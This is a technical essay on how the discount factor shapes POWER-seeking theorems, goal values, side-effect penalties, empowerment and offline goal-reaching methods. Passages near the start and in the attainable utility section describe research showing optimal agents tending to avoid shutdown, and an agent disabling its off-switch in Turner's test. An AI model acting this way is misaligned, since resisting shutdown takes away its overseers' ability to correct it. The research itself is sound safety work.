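Theorem 6.13 and its corollary on shutdown concern average-optimal policies, so they require less than Blackwell optimality. In a deterministic world, the bound in Allamigeon and colleagues guarantees that every optimal policy is also average-optimal once γ/(1−γ) exceeds 4W·C(n+1, 3). Gaubert and colleagues credit the first such bound, also proportional to Wn³, to Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson (1996). Permuting a reward function changes neither n nor W, so the same γ works for its whole orbit, and for every other reward function with whole-number rewards up to W. If such a reward function has a single best long-run pattern, an optimal agent with that γ ends up in it.

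For 100 states with rewards of 0 or 1, the guarantee requires an effective horizon of about 670,000 steps, whereas γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100. An agent may well reach the same pattern at a much lower γ, but the bound doesn't give that value.

The discount factor need not be as close to one if the agent only needs to behave near-optimally. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result by Wang and colleagues (2022) that γ ≥ 1−ε/H is enough for an agent to come within ε of the best average reward, where H measures how long it takes to travel between states. For H = 20 and ε = 0.01, this means γ ≥ 0.9995. But the result requires that the agent can get from any lasting state to any other, which permanent shutdown prevents.

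The claim in the sixth version of the paper by Turner and colleagues concerns a distribution of reward functions, and its threshold for γ also depends on the world. In the earlier choice between Off and a path of forced states leading to nine final ones, with the x² distribution that makes high rewards more common, the path is optimal more often than Off only when γ is above 0.815 for ten forced states, 0.981 for 100 and 0.998 for 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the claim therefore holds with 100 forced states but not with 1,000, where the path is optimal for only 44% of reward functions.

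A γ below the threshold doesn't make an agent safe, because in some environments, such as this one with uniform rewards, the tendency exists at every γ above 0. The limit theorems are certain to apply once γ is "sufficiently close to 1", but a designer often won't know enough about the environment and the rewards to find that point.

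## What does the discount do to the exact value of reaching a goal?

Suppose an agent's only task is to reach a particular state. In a deterministic world, raising γ changes the value of each starting point, but the best route stays the same. If actions have random results, γ can change the route, because it sets how much risk is worth taking to save time. If we average over many goals, the states with the highest value at low γ are those with many neighbours, and at high γ they are usually those closest to all the other states.

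### Two ways to reward arrival

Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two usual reward conventions. In the first, the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal g and 0 at every other step. If the shortest route from state s takes d steps, the optimal value is

$$V^*(s,g) = \gamma^{d}$$

In the second, the agent pays 1 for every step until it reaches the goal and nothing afterwards, which gives

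$$V^*(s,g) = -(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{d-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}$$

We can call the first the arrival value and the second the step-cost value. Three of the five learning methods that Opryshko and colleagues test use step costs.

For any policy, the step-cost value equals (arrival value − 1)/(1−γ). At any given γ, the two conventions therefore rank policies, and the closeness of states, in the same order, but their values behave differently.

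| Steps to the goal | Arrival value, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Step-cost value, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.990 | −6.5 | −9.6 | −10.0 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 0.905 | −10.0 | −63.4 | −95.2 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.00004 | 0.368 | −10.0 | −100.0 | −632.3 |

As γ approaches 1, the arrival value approaches 1 at every distance, so a ten-step route and a thousand-step route have nearly the same value. The step-cost value approaches −d, where d is the number of steps to the goal. At low γ, distant goals have nearly the same value under either convention. At γ = 0.9, for example, the step-cost value of a goal 100 steps away is within 0.0003 of −10, the value of a goal the agent can never reach.

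The theory of POWER uses a third convention, in which the agent receives reward for every step it spends in a state. If the agent can stay in the goal, the goal's value is γ^d/(1−γ), which is the arrival value multiplied by 1/(1−γ). If the agent can't stay there, the two values no longer differ by just this factor, which matters a lot when we average over goals.

The arrival value also makes sense when the outcome of an action is random. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, define it for any policy as the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps the policy takes to reach the goal for the first time. The agent then enters an absorbing state, so what it could do after arriving doesn't matter. In a deterministic world, they note, optimal arrival values satisfy

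$$V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g)$$

for any intermediate state w, with equality if w lies on a shortest route. For example, at γ = 0.99 a trip of 30 steps is worth 0.740 and a trip of 70 steps 0.495, and their product is 0.366, the value of a trip of 100 steps. The inequality holds with random transitions too. The agent can always head for w first and then for g, and if it happens to reach g early, it only gains.

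In a deterministic world, arrival values at a single γ strictly between 0 and 1 also determine every connection between different states, because s is one step from g exactly when the arrival value is γ. Turner proves a similar result for rewards given at every visit, where the values also reveal whether the agent can stay in a state. In the limit γ → 1, the arrival value depends only on whether the agent can get from s to g.

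### When the discount changes the best route

Turner's proposition F.130 shows that in a deterministic environment where one state gives a reward of 1 and every other state gives 0, a policy that always takes the shortest route to the rewarded state is optimal at every γ between 0 and 1. This is because a reward d steps away is discounted by γ^d, which falls as d rises. The result still holds if we add a constant to the reward or multiply it by a positive number, so it also covers a penalty for each step taken to reach the goal, provided the agent can stay in the goal.

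The same proposition allows several goals, provided they give equal rewards and the agent can stay in each. The agent should go to the nearest one at any γ. If the rewards are unequal, the best choice depends on γ. In the four-state world, for example, the agent should pass through the empty hall to the better resting place only when γ is high enough.

States to avoid are different from states to reach. Turner points out that reversing the sign of a reward function can make its optimal policy depend on γ. Suppose two routes lead to the same safe resting place. One crosses a marked state on the first step, and the other crosses two marked states, on the second and third steps. The agent could stay in any of the marked states if it wanted to. If they give 1 each and everything else gives 0, the agent should go to the nearest marked state and stay there, at every γ. If they give −1 each, the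 first route costs γ and the second costs γ² + γ³, so the agent should put off the bad states when γ is below 0.618 and take the shorter bad stretch when γ is above it. (Turner extends proposition F.130 to marked states that are worse than the rest, by what he calls similar logic, but this example is a counterexample to that part.)

Goal rewards are therefore a special case. Turner's theorem F.128 states exactly when a deterministic world has some reward function whose best action changes with γ. He expects the vast majority of deterministic worlds to meet this condition because it is so easy to satisfy.

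If actions have random results, the best route to even a single goal can depend on γ. In Turner's counterexample, the agent can take a risky action that reaches the goal in one step with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the agent somewhere else for good, or it can take a route that always reaches the goal in two steps. The risky action has an arrival value of γ/2 and the sure route γ², so the risky action is better when γ is below 1/2 and the sure route when γ is above it.

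The same calculation works for longer routes. If a gamble saves k steps and succeeds with probability p, the sure route is better when γ^k exceeds p. With 100 steps to save, an agent with γ = 0.99 should accept up to a 63% chance of never reaching the goal. At γ = 0.999 the largest acceptable risk is 9.5%, and at γ = 0.9999 it is 1%. An agent with a short effective horizon may therefore take large risks with a goal it could reach safely, because it gives little weight to reaching the goal late.

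Which route is better can depend on γ even when every route is certain to reach the goal. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, and another takes either 1 step or 21 steps with equal probability. The second averages 11 steps, but γ^T falls quickly at first and then flattens out, so the chance of arriving almost at once can outweigh the risk of a long delay. The second route is better when γ is below about 0.98, and the first is better above that. At γ = 0.9, the second route has a value of 0.505 and the first has a value of 0.349.

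### As γ approaches one

When γ is close to 1, we can approximate the arrival value of a policy by

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}] \approx p\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)\,m\big)$$

where p is the probability that the policy ever reaches the goal and m is the average number of steps it takes when it does. In the limit only p is left, so the value of a goal becomes the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach it.

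In a finite world, once γ is close enough to 1, the best policy therefore has the highest possible chance of reaching the goal and, among policies that share that chance, the shortest average trip. This means one irreversible mistake outweighs any delay. If each step gives a reward of −1, the value of a policy that fails with positive probability falls without limit as γ approaches 1, because each failure contributes −1/(1−γ).

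If the agent can keep trying after it fails, however, it is certain to arrive eventually and the limit is 1. In the chain from the previous section, where the agent needs ten heads in a row, this takes 2,046 tosses on average. The arrival value of the end of the chain is therefore still only 0.04 at γ = 0.99 and 0.33 at γ = 0.999.

### Averaging over goals

The value of one goal says nothing about how good a position is for goals in general. To measure that, we can average the arrival value over all N−1 other states in a deterministic world:

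$$A(s,\gamma) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{g\neq s}\gamma^{d(s,g)}$$

A goal that the agent can't reach adds nothing to A. If we read γ as the chance that an episode continues after each step, A is the chance that an agent sent to a randomly chosen state gets there before the episode ends.

When γ is small, only goals one step away contribute much, so A is about γ times the fraction of other states that are one step away. As γ approaches 1, A approaches the fraction of other states that the agent can reach. If the agent can reach all of them, then for γ close to 1, A is about 1 − (1−γ)d, where d is the mean distance to the other states.

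In a town with one square, three crossroads and nine houses, the square connects to the three crossroads, each crossroads connects to three houses, and the agent can walk in both directions. A crossroads has four neighbours and the square has three, but the mean distance to the other twelve places is 1.75 steps from the square and 2.17 from a crossroads.

| Average arrival value | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
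|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.033 | 0.313 | 0.833 | 0.983 | 1 |
| Crossroads | 0.036 | 0.271 | 0.800 | 0.979 | 1 |

A crossroads is better than the square when γ is below 1/6 and worse when γ is above 1/6. The difference between them shrinks to zero as γ approaches 0 or 1.

Network scientists measure how central a node is with almost the same quantity, called decay centrality, which is the sum above without the division by N−1. *Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016) credits it to Matthew Jackson and motivates the discount by the chance that information gets lost on each link. In *On Decay Centrality*, Tsakas (2016) proves how the measure ranks nodes at low and high γ in connected networks whose links run both ways. For small enough γ, the node with more neighbours scores higher, and ties go to the node with more nodes at distance two, then at distance three, and so on. For γ close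 enough to 1, the node with the smaller total distance to all others scores higher. Researchers had previously linked the measure at high γ only to the number of nodes within reach.

Tsakas also gives a condition that settles the comparison at every γ. One node scores higher than another if it has at least as many nodes within every distance and more within at least one. In the town, neither the square nor a crossroads meets this condition, because a crossroads has more places within one step and the square has more within two.

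In Tsakas's simulations of random networks, the top-scoring node almost always has either the most neighbours or the smallest total distance. Tsakas suggests choosing by number of neighbours when the discount is below 0.5 and by total distance when it is above, which usually finds a node near the top. Agents normally have a γ far above 0.5, so this would suggest that mean distance matters most for them.

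The random networks have short paths, unlike many of the worlds agents move through. Suppose a road has 101 junctions in a row, with 50 houses attached to the junction at each end. The average distance to the other places is 38 steps from the middle junction and 51 from either end. But at γ = 0.9, the arrival values of all other places add up to 54 at an end and only 18 in the middle. The two totals are equal at γ = 0.98, where the effective horizon equals the number of houses at each end. Above that, the middle's total is larger. So in large worlds with long distances, an agent's average goal value can depend mostly on its immediate surroundings, even at discount factors that seem far-sighted.

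Tsakas's theorems may not always carry over from networks to agents, because they cover only two-way links and agents can often make moves that they can't undo. Decay centrality works on any network, as *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) notes, but that paper counts the nodes that can reach s. For an agent in s, we should instead count the nodes it can reach from there.

Step costs correspond to closeness centrality, an older network measure equal to the inverse of the total distance to all other nodes. As γ approaches 1, the average step-cost value approaches minus the mean distance if the agent can reach every goal, but falls without limit if even one goal is out of reach. *Computing Classic Closeness Centrality, at Scale* (2014) describes the same contrast between closeness, which emphasizes the penalty for far nodes, and decay centrality, which emphasizes the reward from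 near ones and stays well defined when parts of the network are disconnected.

### Passing through a state and keeping it

To compare average goal value with POWER, we can use a distribution of reward functions that puts a reward of 1 on a single state, chosen at random from all N, and 0 on the rest. Let d(s,g) be the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to g (at least one, so that for g = s it is the time to return), and let c(g) be the length of the shortest loop from g back to itself. In a deterministic world, POWER is then

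$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac1N\sum_{g}\gamma^{d(s,g)-1}\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{c(g)}}$$

If the agent can stay in g, then c(g) is 1 and the fraction equals 1. If it can stay in every state, POWER with single-state rewards is (A/γ + 1)/N, where A is the sum of arrival values and the 1 comes from the current state. So if the agent can stay in each place in the town, POWER with these rewards ranks the square and a crossroads in the same order as average goal value does, and the order switches at the same point, γ = 1/6.

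The two measures differ when the agent can't stay in some states. If the shortest loop through g has c(g) steps, g's contribution to the sum approaches 1/c(g) as γ approaches 1. If the agent can never return to g, c(g) is infinite, the fraction is 1−γ, and the contribution approaches 0. The arrival value approaches 1 in all these cases. At γ = 1, average goal value therefore counts every state the agent can visit, whereas POWER counts only states it can keep occupying or returning to.

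Suppose an agent is about to enter either a corridor or a room. The corridor is one-way, with ten states in a row followed by a terminal state, so the agent can reach 11 states. The room has three connected states, so the agent can reach only 3. It can enter the room at any of these states and stay in any of them.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of arrival values, corridor | 1.00 | 6.18 | 10.36 | 11 |
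| Sum of arrival values, room | 1.50 | 2.70 | 2.97 | 3 |
| POWER with uniform rewards, corridor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| POWER with uniform rewards, room | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The corridor's average goal value exceeds the room's once γ is above about 0.67, and is almost four times as high as γ approaches 1. But the room has higher POWER at every γ. This also holds for single-state rewards, where POWER is 1/N in the corridor and 3/N in the room regardless of γ. The measures disagree because the agent in the corridor has no choices but will visit all 11 states, and averaging arrival values counts each of them.

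The disagreement comes from what happens after the agent reaches a goal. The arrival convention treats each goal as the end of the run, so the agent never has to leave a goal it would in fact only pass through. In effect, each goal is a terminal state in its own version of the world. Turner and colleagues' theorems compare different reward functions in one fixed world, so they don't apply directly to arrival values.

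The right measure depends on the task. An agent delivering a parcel to an address only needs to pass through it, while an agent guarding the address needs to be able to stay there. But being able to reach more goals isn't evidence that an agent has more POWER. Treating it as evidence is a larger mistake when γ is high, because distant states along a forced path then count almost fully.

### Relative reachability

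In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced *relative reachability*, a penalty for side effects that uses arrival values directly. It compares the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and penalizes the agent for states that are harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. In a deterministic world, the discounted reachability of a state d steps away is γ^d, and the undiscounted reachability is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't.

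Undiscounted reachability penalizes an agent only for making states permanently unreachable, while discounted reachability also penalizes it for making them take longer to reach. The choice of γ determines how large the penalty for delay is relative to the penalty for permanent loss. A delay of k steps incurs a fraction 1−γ^k of the penalty for losing the state altogether. At γ = 0.996, which Turner uses to match the original experiments, that fraction is 4% for a delay of ten steps and 63% for a delay of 250.

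The difference affected one of Turner's test worlds, in which a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break at the end unless the agent rescues it for a reward. With the do-nothing baseline, where the vase breaks, discounted relative reachability made the agent collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Once the vase is safe, states with a broken vase take a few more steps to reach than they do from the baseline, so the agent is penalized until the vase breaks. Turner reports that Krakovna and colleagues note that undiscounted reachability avoids this behaviour. The agent could still break the vase, so no state has become unreachable and there is no penalty.

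Turner has a related result that bounds the loss from early mistakes an agent can reverse. Suppose the agent follows some policy for t steps, always ends up where it can return to its starting state within k steps, and then receives the correct objective from its supervisor. Its loss from the early mistakes, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible values, is at most 1−γ^(t+k). For t + k = 20, the bound is 88% at γ = 0.9, 18% at 0.99 and 2% at 0.999. For any fixed t + k, it falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

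### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachability with the optimal values of a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each auxiliary function, Turner takes the absolute difference between the optimal value after the agent's action and the optimal value after doing nothing. He adds up these differences and divides the total by the sum of the optimal values after doing nothing.

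With uniform random rewards, the scaled penalty for an ordinary reversible step is at most about 2(1−γ), which is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 0.008 at γ = 0.996. The bound shrinks as γ rises because the change in optimal value stays below 1 on average, while the values themselves grow with the effective horizon. If the agent ends all further reward, such as by finishing the episode, the scaled penalty is 1 at every γ.

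Turner tested different discount factors (γ) in small grid worlds, with 30 random auxiliary functions as the default. A low γ led to heavy penalties for movement, because the auxiliary values then depended on the agent's immediate surroundings. In a task where the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, the best γ was about 0.996, an effective horizon of 250 steps in episodes of at most 20. Performance got worse as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary values took more experience to learn. The decline at high γ therefore comes from learning and doesn't contradict the exact result, in which raising γ only widens the gap between ordinary movement and irreversible damage.

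A high γ didn't help with delayed effects. In another test, a supervisor switches the agent off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. If an auxiliary function gives 1 for each step the agent stays on, disabling the switch on the first step is worth 1/(1−γ). Doing nothing on that step is worth γ/(1−γ), because the agent could still disable the switch on the next one. The unscaled penalty is the difference between these values, which is 1 at any γ, even though avoiding shutdown is worth 250 at γ = 0.996. With single-step comparisons, the agent disabled the switch unless the weight on the scaled penalty was above 1 (the default was 0.67). Turner fixed this by comparing the two branches several steps later, when one has led to shutdown and the other hasn't.

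The thesis also treats the average size of these value differences over a distribution of reward functions as a distance between states. Multiplied by 1−γ, this distance has a limit as γ approaches 1, and that limit depends only on which recurrent state distributions are available from each state. It is zero between states that can reach each other with certainty. If moving to one state leaves a strict subset of the distributions available from another, the first state is further from the starting state.

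The distance is at least as large as the difference in average optimal value, so the method penalizes gains in POWER as well as losses. The distance can also be large when POWER doesn't change. With uniform rewards, for example, two different dead ends both have a POWER of 1/2, but their normalized distance is 1/3 at every γ because one is usually noticeably better under a given reward function.

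### Empowerment

*Empowerment*, an older measure of control from information theory, is the largest amount of information that an agent's next n actions can carry about what it will observe afterwards. In a deterministic world where the agent observes the state, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. It has no discount factor, and the horizon n determines how many steps ahead it covers.

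In the corridor, the agent can be in only one state after any number of steps, so its empowerment is 0 bits at every n. In the room, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at every n. Empowerment therefore agrees with POWER here and disagrees with average goal value, because it depends on which states the agent could be in at one particular time rather than which states it could ever visit.

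But n is a sharp cutoff, while γ discounts gradually. The earlier state A has ten next states, then one terminal state, and B has one next state, then a choice of two terminal states. A's empowerment is 3.3 bits for n = 1 and 0 for every larger n, while B's is 0 for n = 1 and 1 bit for every larger n. The ranking flips between n = 1 and n = 2, and at every n one of the two states appears to have no control. Turner criticizes empowerment for this sensitivity to an arbitrary horizon. The POWER of both states, however, changes smoothly with γ.

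He also conjectures a link between the two measures. Let μ be the mean reward, and let Mₙ be the expected highest reward among as many independent draws as there are states the agent can be in after n steps. For a deterministic world that contains an absorbing state, the conjecture is that for every n

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) \ge (1-w_n)\,\mu + w_n M_n, \qquad w_n = (1-\gamma)\gamma^{n-1}$$

The weight wₙ is the share of the discounted future that falls on step n, so the agent should do at least as well as picking the best state available at that step and getting the average reward at every other step. For a fixed n, wₙ goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so empowerment at any single horizon would give no useful lower bound on POWER in the limit.

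The conjecture needs a stronger condition than the one Turner gives. Suppose an agent can move to either of two states and must then alternate between them forever. Its empowerment is 1 bit at every n because its first move determines where it will be at any later time. Its POWER with uniform rewards is (2+γ)/(3(1+γ)), which at γ = 0.5 is 0.556, below the conjectured bound of 0.583 for n = 1. Adding an absorbing state that this agent can't reach satisfies Turner's condition without changing either number.

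## How does the discount shape goal values that are learned from data?

An agent usually estimates goal values with a neural network trained on recorded behaviour, and the errors in those estimates can be larger than the differences between the values of neighbouring states. Raising γ gives distant goals more weight, but it also makes states near a goal harder to tell apart and lets errors build up over more steps. Much recent work on goal-reaching agents is about getting a long horizon without these problems.

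### What one step is worth

One extra step to the goal lowers the arrival value from γ^d to γ^(d+1), a gap of

$$\gamma^{d}-\gamma^{d+1}=\gamma^{d}(1-\gamma)$$

An agent that follows estimated values chooses well only if the estimates preserve this gap, γ^d(1−γ). The gap is tiny for distant goals when γ is low, and for every goal when γ is near 1. Setting its derivative with respect to γ to zero gives a maximum at γ = d/(d+1). The effective horizon that best separates neighbouring states is therefore d+1 steps, about the distance to the goal.

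| Steps to the goal | Gap at γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Best γ | Gap at the best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.909 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.004 | 0.0009 | 0.990 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.999 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Suppose a network can tell two arrival values apart only if they differ by more than 0.002. At γ = 0.9 it can order neighbouring states up to 37 steps from the goal, and at γ = 0.99 up to 160 steps. At γ = 0.999 it can't order them at any distance, because the gap between their values never exceeds 0.001. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, attribute failures on long tasks to discounting, which shrinks the differences between the values of distant states until they fall below the network's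 error.

With step costs, the gap is γ^d, which grows with γ at every distance, but the range of possible values, 1/(1−γ), also grows. If the network's errors grow in proportion to that range, the comparison is the same as with arrival values. If they grow more slowly, a high γ does less harm near the goal than the table suggests.

Training the network on a logit scale can also help. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) train the network to output the logit of the arrival value, log(V/(1−V)), with a loss that is more sensitive to small differences between low values. At γ = 0.99, one extra step changes the logit by 0.10 when the goal is 10 steps away, 0.016 at 100 steps and 0.010 at 1,000. The change in the value itself shrinks by a factor of about 20,000 over the same range. Park and colleagues found that using logits to train the policy was crucial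 on long tasks. To order states one step apart correctly when the goal is 1,000 steps away, the network still needs to estimate a value of 0.00004 to within about 1%.

### How errors build up

Most of these methods learn by bootstrapping. The training target for V(s,g) is the reward for one step plus γ times the network's current estimate at the next state, so any error in that estimate passes into the target. If every target adds an error b, the estimate at distance d is off by

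$$b\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{d-1}) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}$$

Over a distance of 1,000 steps, a constant error of b per step adds up, after discounting, to about 10b for γ = 0.9, 100b for 0.99 and 632b for 0.999. An error that is the same everywhere wouldn't change the order of states. Errors do harm when they differ between routes.

Park and colleagues isolated this effect in a toy combination-lock task. The task has H states in a row, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action from one-step targets, and a version whose targets look 64 steps ahead. The correct values are the same for both versions, but the 64-step version needs 1/64 as many rounds of bootstrapping.

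As H rose from 256 to 4,096, the one-step version's success rate fell faster. The two versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version was much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little. The experiment used γ = 1, so discounting can't have caused the failure. Even a value function whose gaps never shrink is hard to learn through a long chain of estimates. Park and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might learn it.

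### A lower discount as protection

In their 2015 paper *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis showed that an agent planning with a model estimated from limited data can do better with a lower γ than the one that defines its task. A lower γ shortens the planning horizon, so fewer policies can look optimal by chance, much as a simpler statistical model is less likely to fit noise.

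For example, suppose action A gives a reward of 1 now, action B gives nothing, and each leads to its own resting place. The two resting places give the same reward, but the agent's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 per step. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 wrongly picks B about 6% of the time. At γ = 0.99 it picks B 44% of the time, because 99 steps' worth of error usually outweighs the reward of 1. But a lower γ also makes the agent less sensitive to real differences. If B's resting place really did give 0.05 more per step, B would be better at γ = 0.99, and an agent planning with γ = 0.9 would usually miss it.

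Ron Amit, Ron Meir and Kamil Ciosek (2020) showed that for several bootstrapping methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the training loss. Hao Hu and colleagues (2022) found that when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, a lower γ also makes it pessimistic, as if it were planning for the worst plausible version of the world.

A lower γ has much less to offer when the only reward is at a distant goal, since there is no nearby reward to protect. Suppose one route takes 100 steps and another 110, each round of bootstrapping adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent pays 1 per step. The agent picks the shorter route with these probabilities:

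| Training target | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 50% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Ten steps ahead | 50% | 87% | 98% | 99% |

Lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 cuts the standard deviation of the error in comparing the routes from 14.5 to 3.2, but it also cuts the difference between their values from 10 to 0.0002, so the agent's choice is close to random. Looking ten steps ahead reduces the number of errors without shrinking the difference. Real errors are neither independent nor equally large in long and short targets, but the calculation explains why researchers have mostly kept γ high and tried to shorten the chain of estimates.

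### Choosing subgoals

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), an early remedy that became a standard baseline, kept the value function unchanged but changed how the agent used it. The method is for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. It trains one goal-conditioned value function and extracts two policies from it. The high-level policy picks a subgoal k steps ahead, and the low-level policy picks actions to reach that subgoal.

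Both policies compare values that are easier to tell apart. With step costs, γ = 0.99 and a goal 500 steps away, one step towards the goal raises the exact value by 0.0066, while 25 steps raise it by 0.188, 28 times as much. Once the agent has a subgoal 25 steps away, a single step towards it raises the exact value for that subgoal by 0.79.

The paper analyses the gain on a line where the agent can move left or right. It sets γ = 1 and assumes that the noise in each estimated value is σ times the true value. With the goal T steps away, a policy that compares single steps moves in the wrong direction with probability

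$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With subgoals k steps away, the probability of error is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{(T/k)^2+1}}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{k^2+1}}\right)$$

For σ = 0.1 and T = 100, the single-step policy goes the wrong way 44% of the time. Subgoals 10 steps away reduce this to at most 16%. With subgoals 2 or 50 steps away, the bound is 39%, because one of the two policies must then make a hard comparison.

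OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-reaching, allows a direct test because it includes a method with the same kind of value function as HIQL but a single policy. Dutenhefner and colleagues report that for a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze, the single policy reaches the goal in 16% of attempts and HIQL in 91%. For a simulated humanoid in a maze of the same layout, the scores are 2% and 49%. Both methods learn values in the same way, so the single policy was failing to use information already in its value function.

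Hierarchical methods of this kind help by giving each policy a shorter effective horizon. This doesn't require abstraction in the usual sense, where an agent commits to a plan for several steps. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these methods usually pick a new subgoal at every step.

### Looking several steps ahead

A multi-step target, unlike subgoals, shortens the chain of estimates behind the value function. It adds up the rewards recorded in the data over the next n steps and bootstraps only from the state reached after them. With n = 50, a 4,000-step route needs about 80 rounds of bootstrapping.

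The saving relies on the recorded behaviour being reasonably efficient over n steps. If a recorded trajectory takes 50 steps to get only 10 steps closer to the goal, its target counts all 50. Training can favour the better trajectories in the data, but it can't find a shortcut inside a segment that it always treats as one unit.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on four very hard OGBench tasks with up to a billion recorded transitions each, a thousand times the usual amount. They used γ = 0.999, compared with 0.99 on easier versions of the tasks. None of the standard methods solved all four tasks, and networks of up to 591 million parameters didn't fix the problem. The same methods generally did well on versions with fewer cubes or buttons, so the data collection method wasn't the obstacle.

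They then shortened the horizon of the value function, of the policy, or of both. Their method, SHARSA, shortens both. It learns from the data which states tend to follow n steps later, samples 32 of them as candidate subgoals, and picks the one with the highest multi-step value. A low-level policy then imitates the recorded actions that lead to that subgoal. The version of SHARSA that also ranks individual actions by value was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them.

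Jeon and Lee later compared these approaches on a similar set of tasks. The success rates, in percent, are:

| Task | One-step targets | Multi-step targets | HIQL | SHARSA | Contrastive | Jeon and Lee's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3 | 78 | 25 | 42 | 62 | 93 |
| Button puzzle, 20 buttons | 19 | 92 | 12 | 90 | 1 | 100 |
| Button puzzle, 24 buttons | 13 | 53 | 4 | 55 | 0 | 87 |
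| Moving four cubes | 20 | 21 | 62 | 74 | 22 | 37 |
| Moving eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |

Multi-step targets help a lot in the maze and the puzzles but not with the cubes, where subgoals help instead, so errors in long-range values can't be the only problem. Park and colleagues argue that even with perfect values, the mapping from a state and a distant goal to the right action can be too complicated for one policy to learn. Choosing γ well wouldn't solve that problem.

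### Learning short distances first

Jeon and Lee's method, DCRL, also changes the order of learning. It repeatedly splits a recorded segment in half until each piece is one step long, then learns the values of the short pieces before those of the longer ones they make up. Since arrival values multiply along a route, the method can combine the values of two halves without choosing the best of several noisy estimates.

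For a segment of H steps, ordinary multi-step targets need a chain of ⌈H/n⌉ − 1 estimates, while the split needs ⌈log₂(H/n)⌉. With H = 4,000 and n = 50, the chains are 79 and 7 estimates long. In the combination-lock task, DCRL's error stayed fairly flat as H grew from 256 to 2,048, while the error of multi-step bootstrapping rose quickly. Learning the long pieces before the short ones cut DCRL's success rate in the giant maze from 93% to 18%.

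The short chain applies only to recorded routes. To find shorter routes that combine parts of different trajectories, DCRL also uses ordinary multi-step bootstrapping, whose chain still grows in proportion to H. DCRL did no better than multi-step bootstrapping alone with n = 1 or 5, but did better from n = 25 upwards.

### Raising the discount compared with taking longer strides

In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a higher γ is enough. They first investigated why HIQL still fails in the largest mazes. When they replaced its high-level policy with one that always supplied a good subgoal, success rose from below 20% on many tasks to around 90%. This showed that the low-level policy was working and that the original high-level policy was choosing poor subgoals.

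The way HIQL trains its policies suggests why. Each policy copies the choices in the data, weighting each by exp(βA), where A is the resulting rise in value and β is a constant, set to 3 in the standard maze settings. With exact values at γ = 0.99, a subgoal 25 steps closer to the goal has a weight of 1.76 when the goal is 500 steps away, but only 1.004 when it is 1,000 steps away. A weight of 1 means plain copying, so at 1,000 steps the high-level policy copies good and bad subgoals almost equally. Any error in the values makes this worse.

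Ahn and colleagues compared the learned values with the exact values along near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps. The two matched well close to the goal. Farther away, the learned values did not rise steadily towards the goal, so a subgoal that made progress could have a lower value than the current state.

Their method, OTA, treats n recorded steps as one long step, with a single cost of 1 and a single discount of γ. Its exact value at distance d is then

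$$V(s,g) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{d/n}}{1-\gamma}$$

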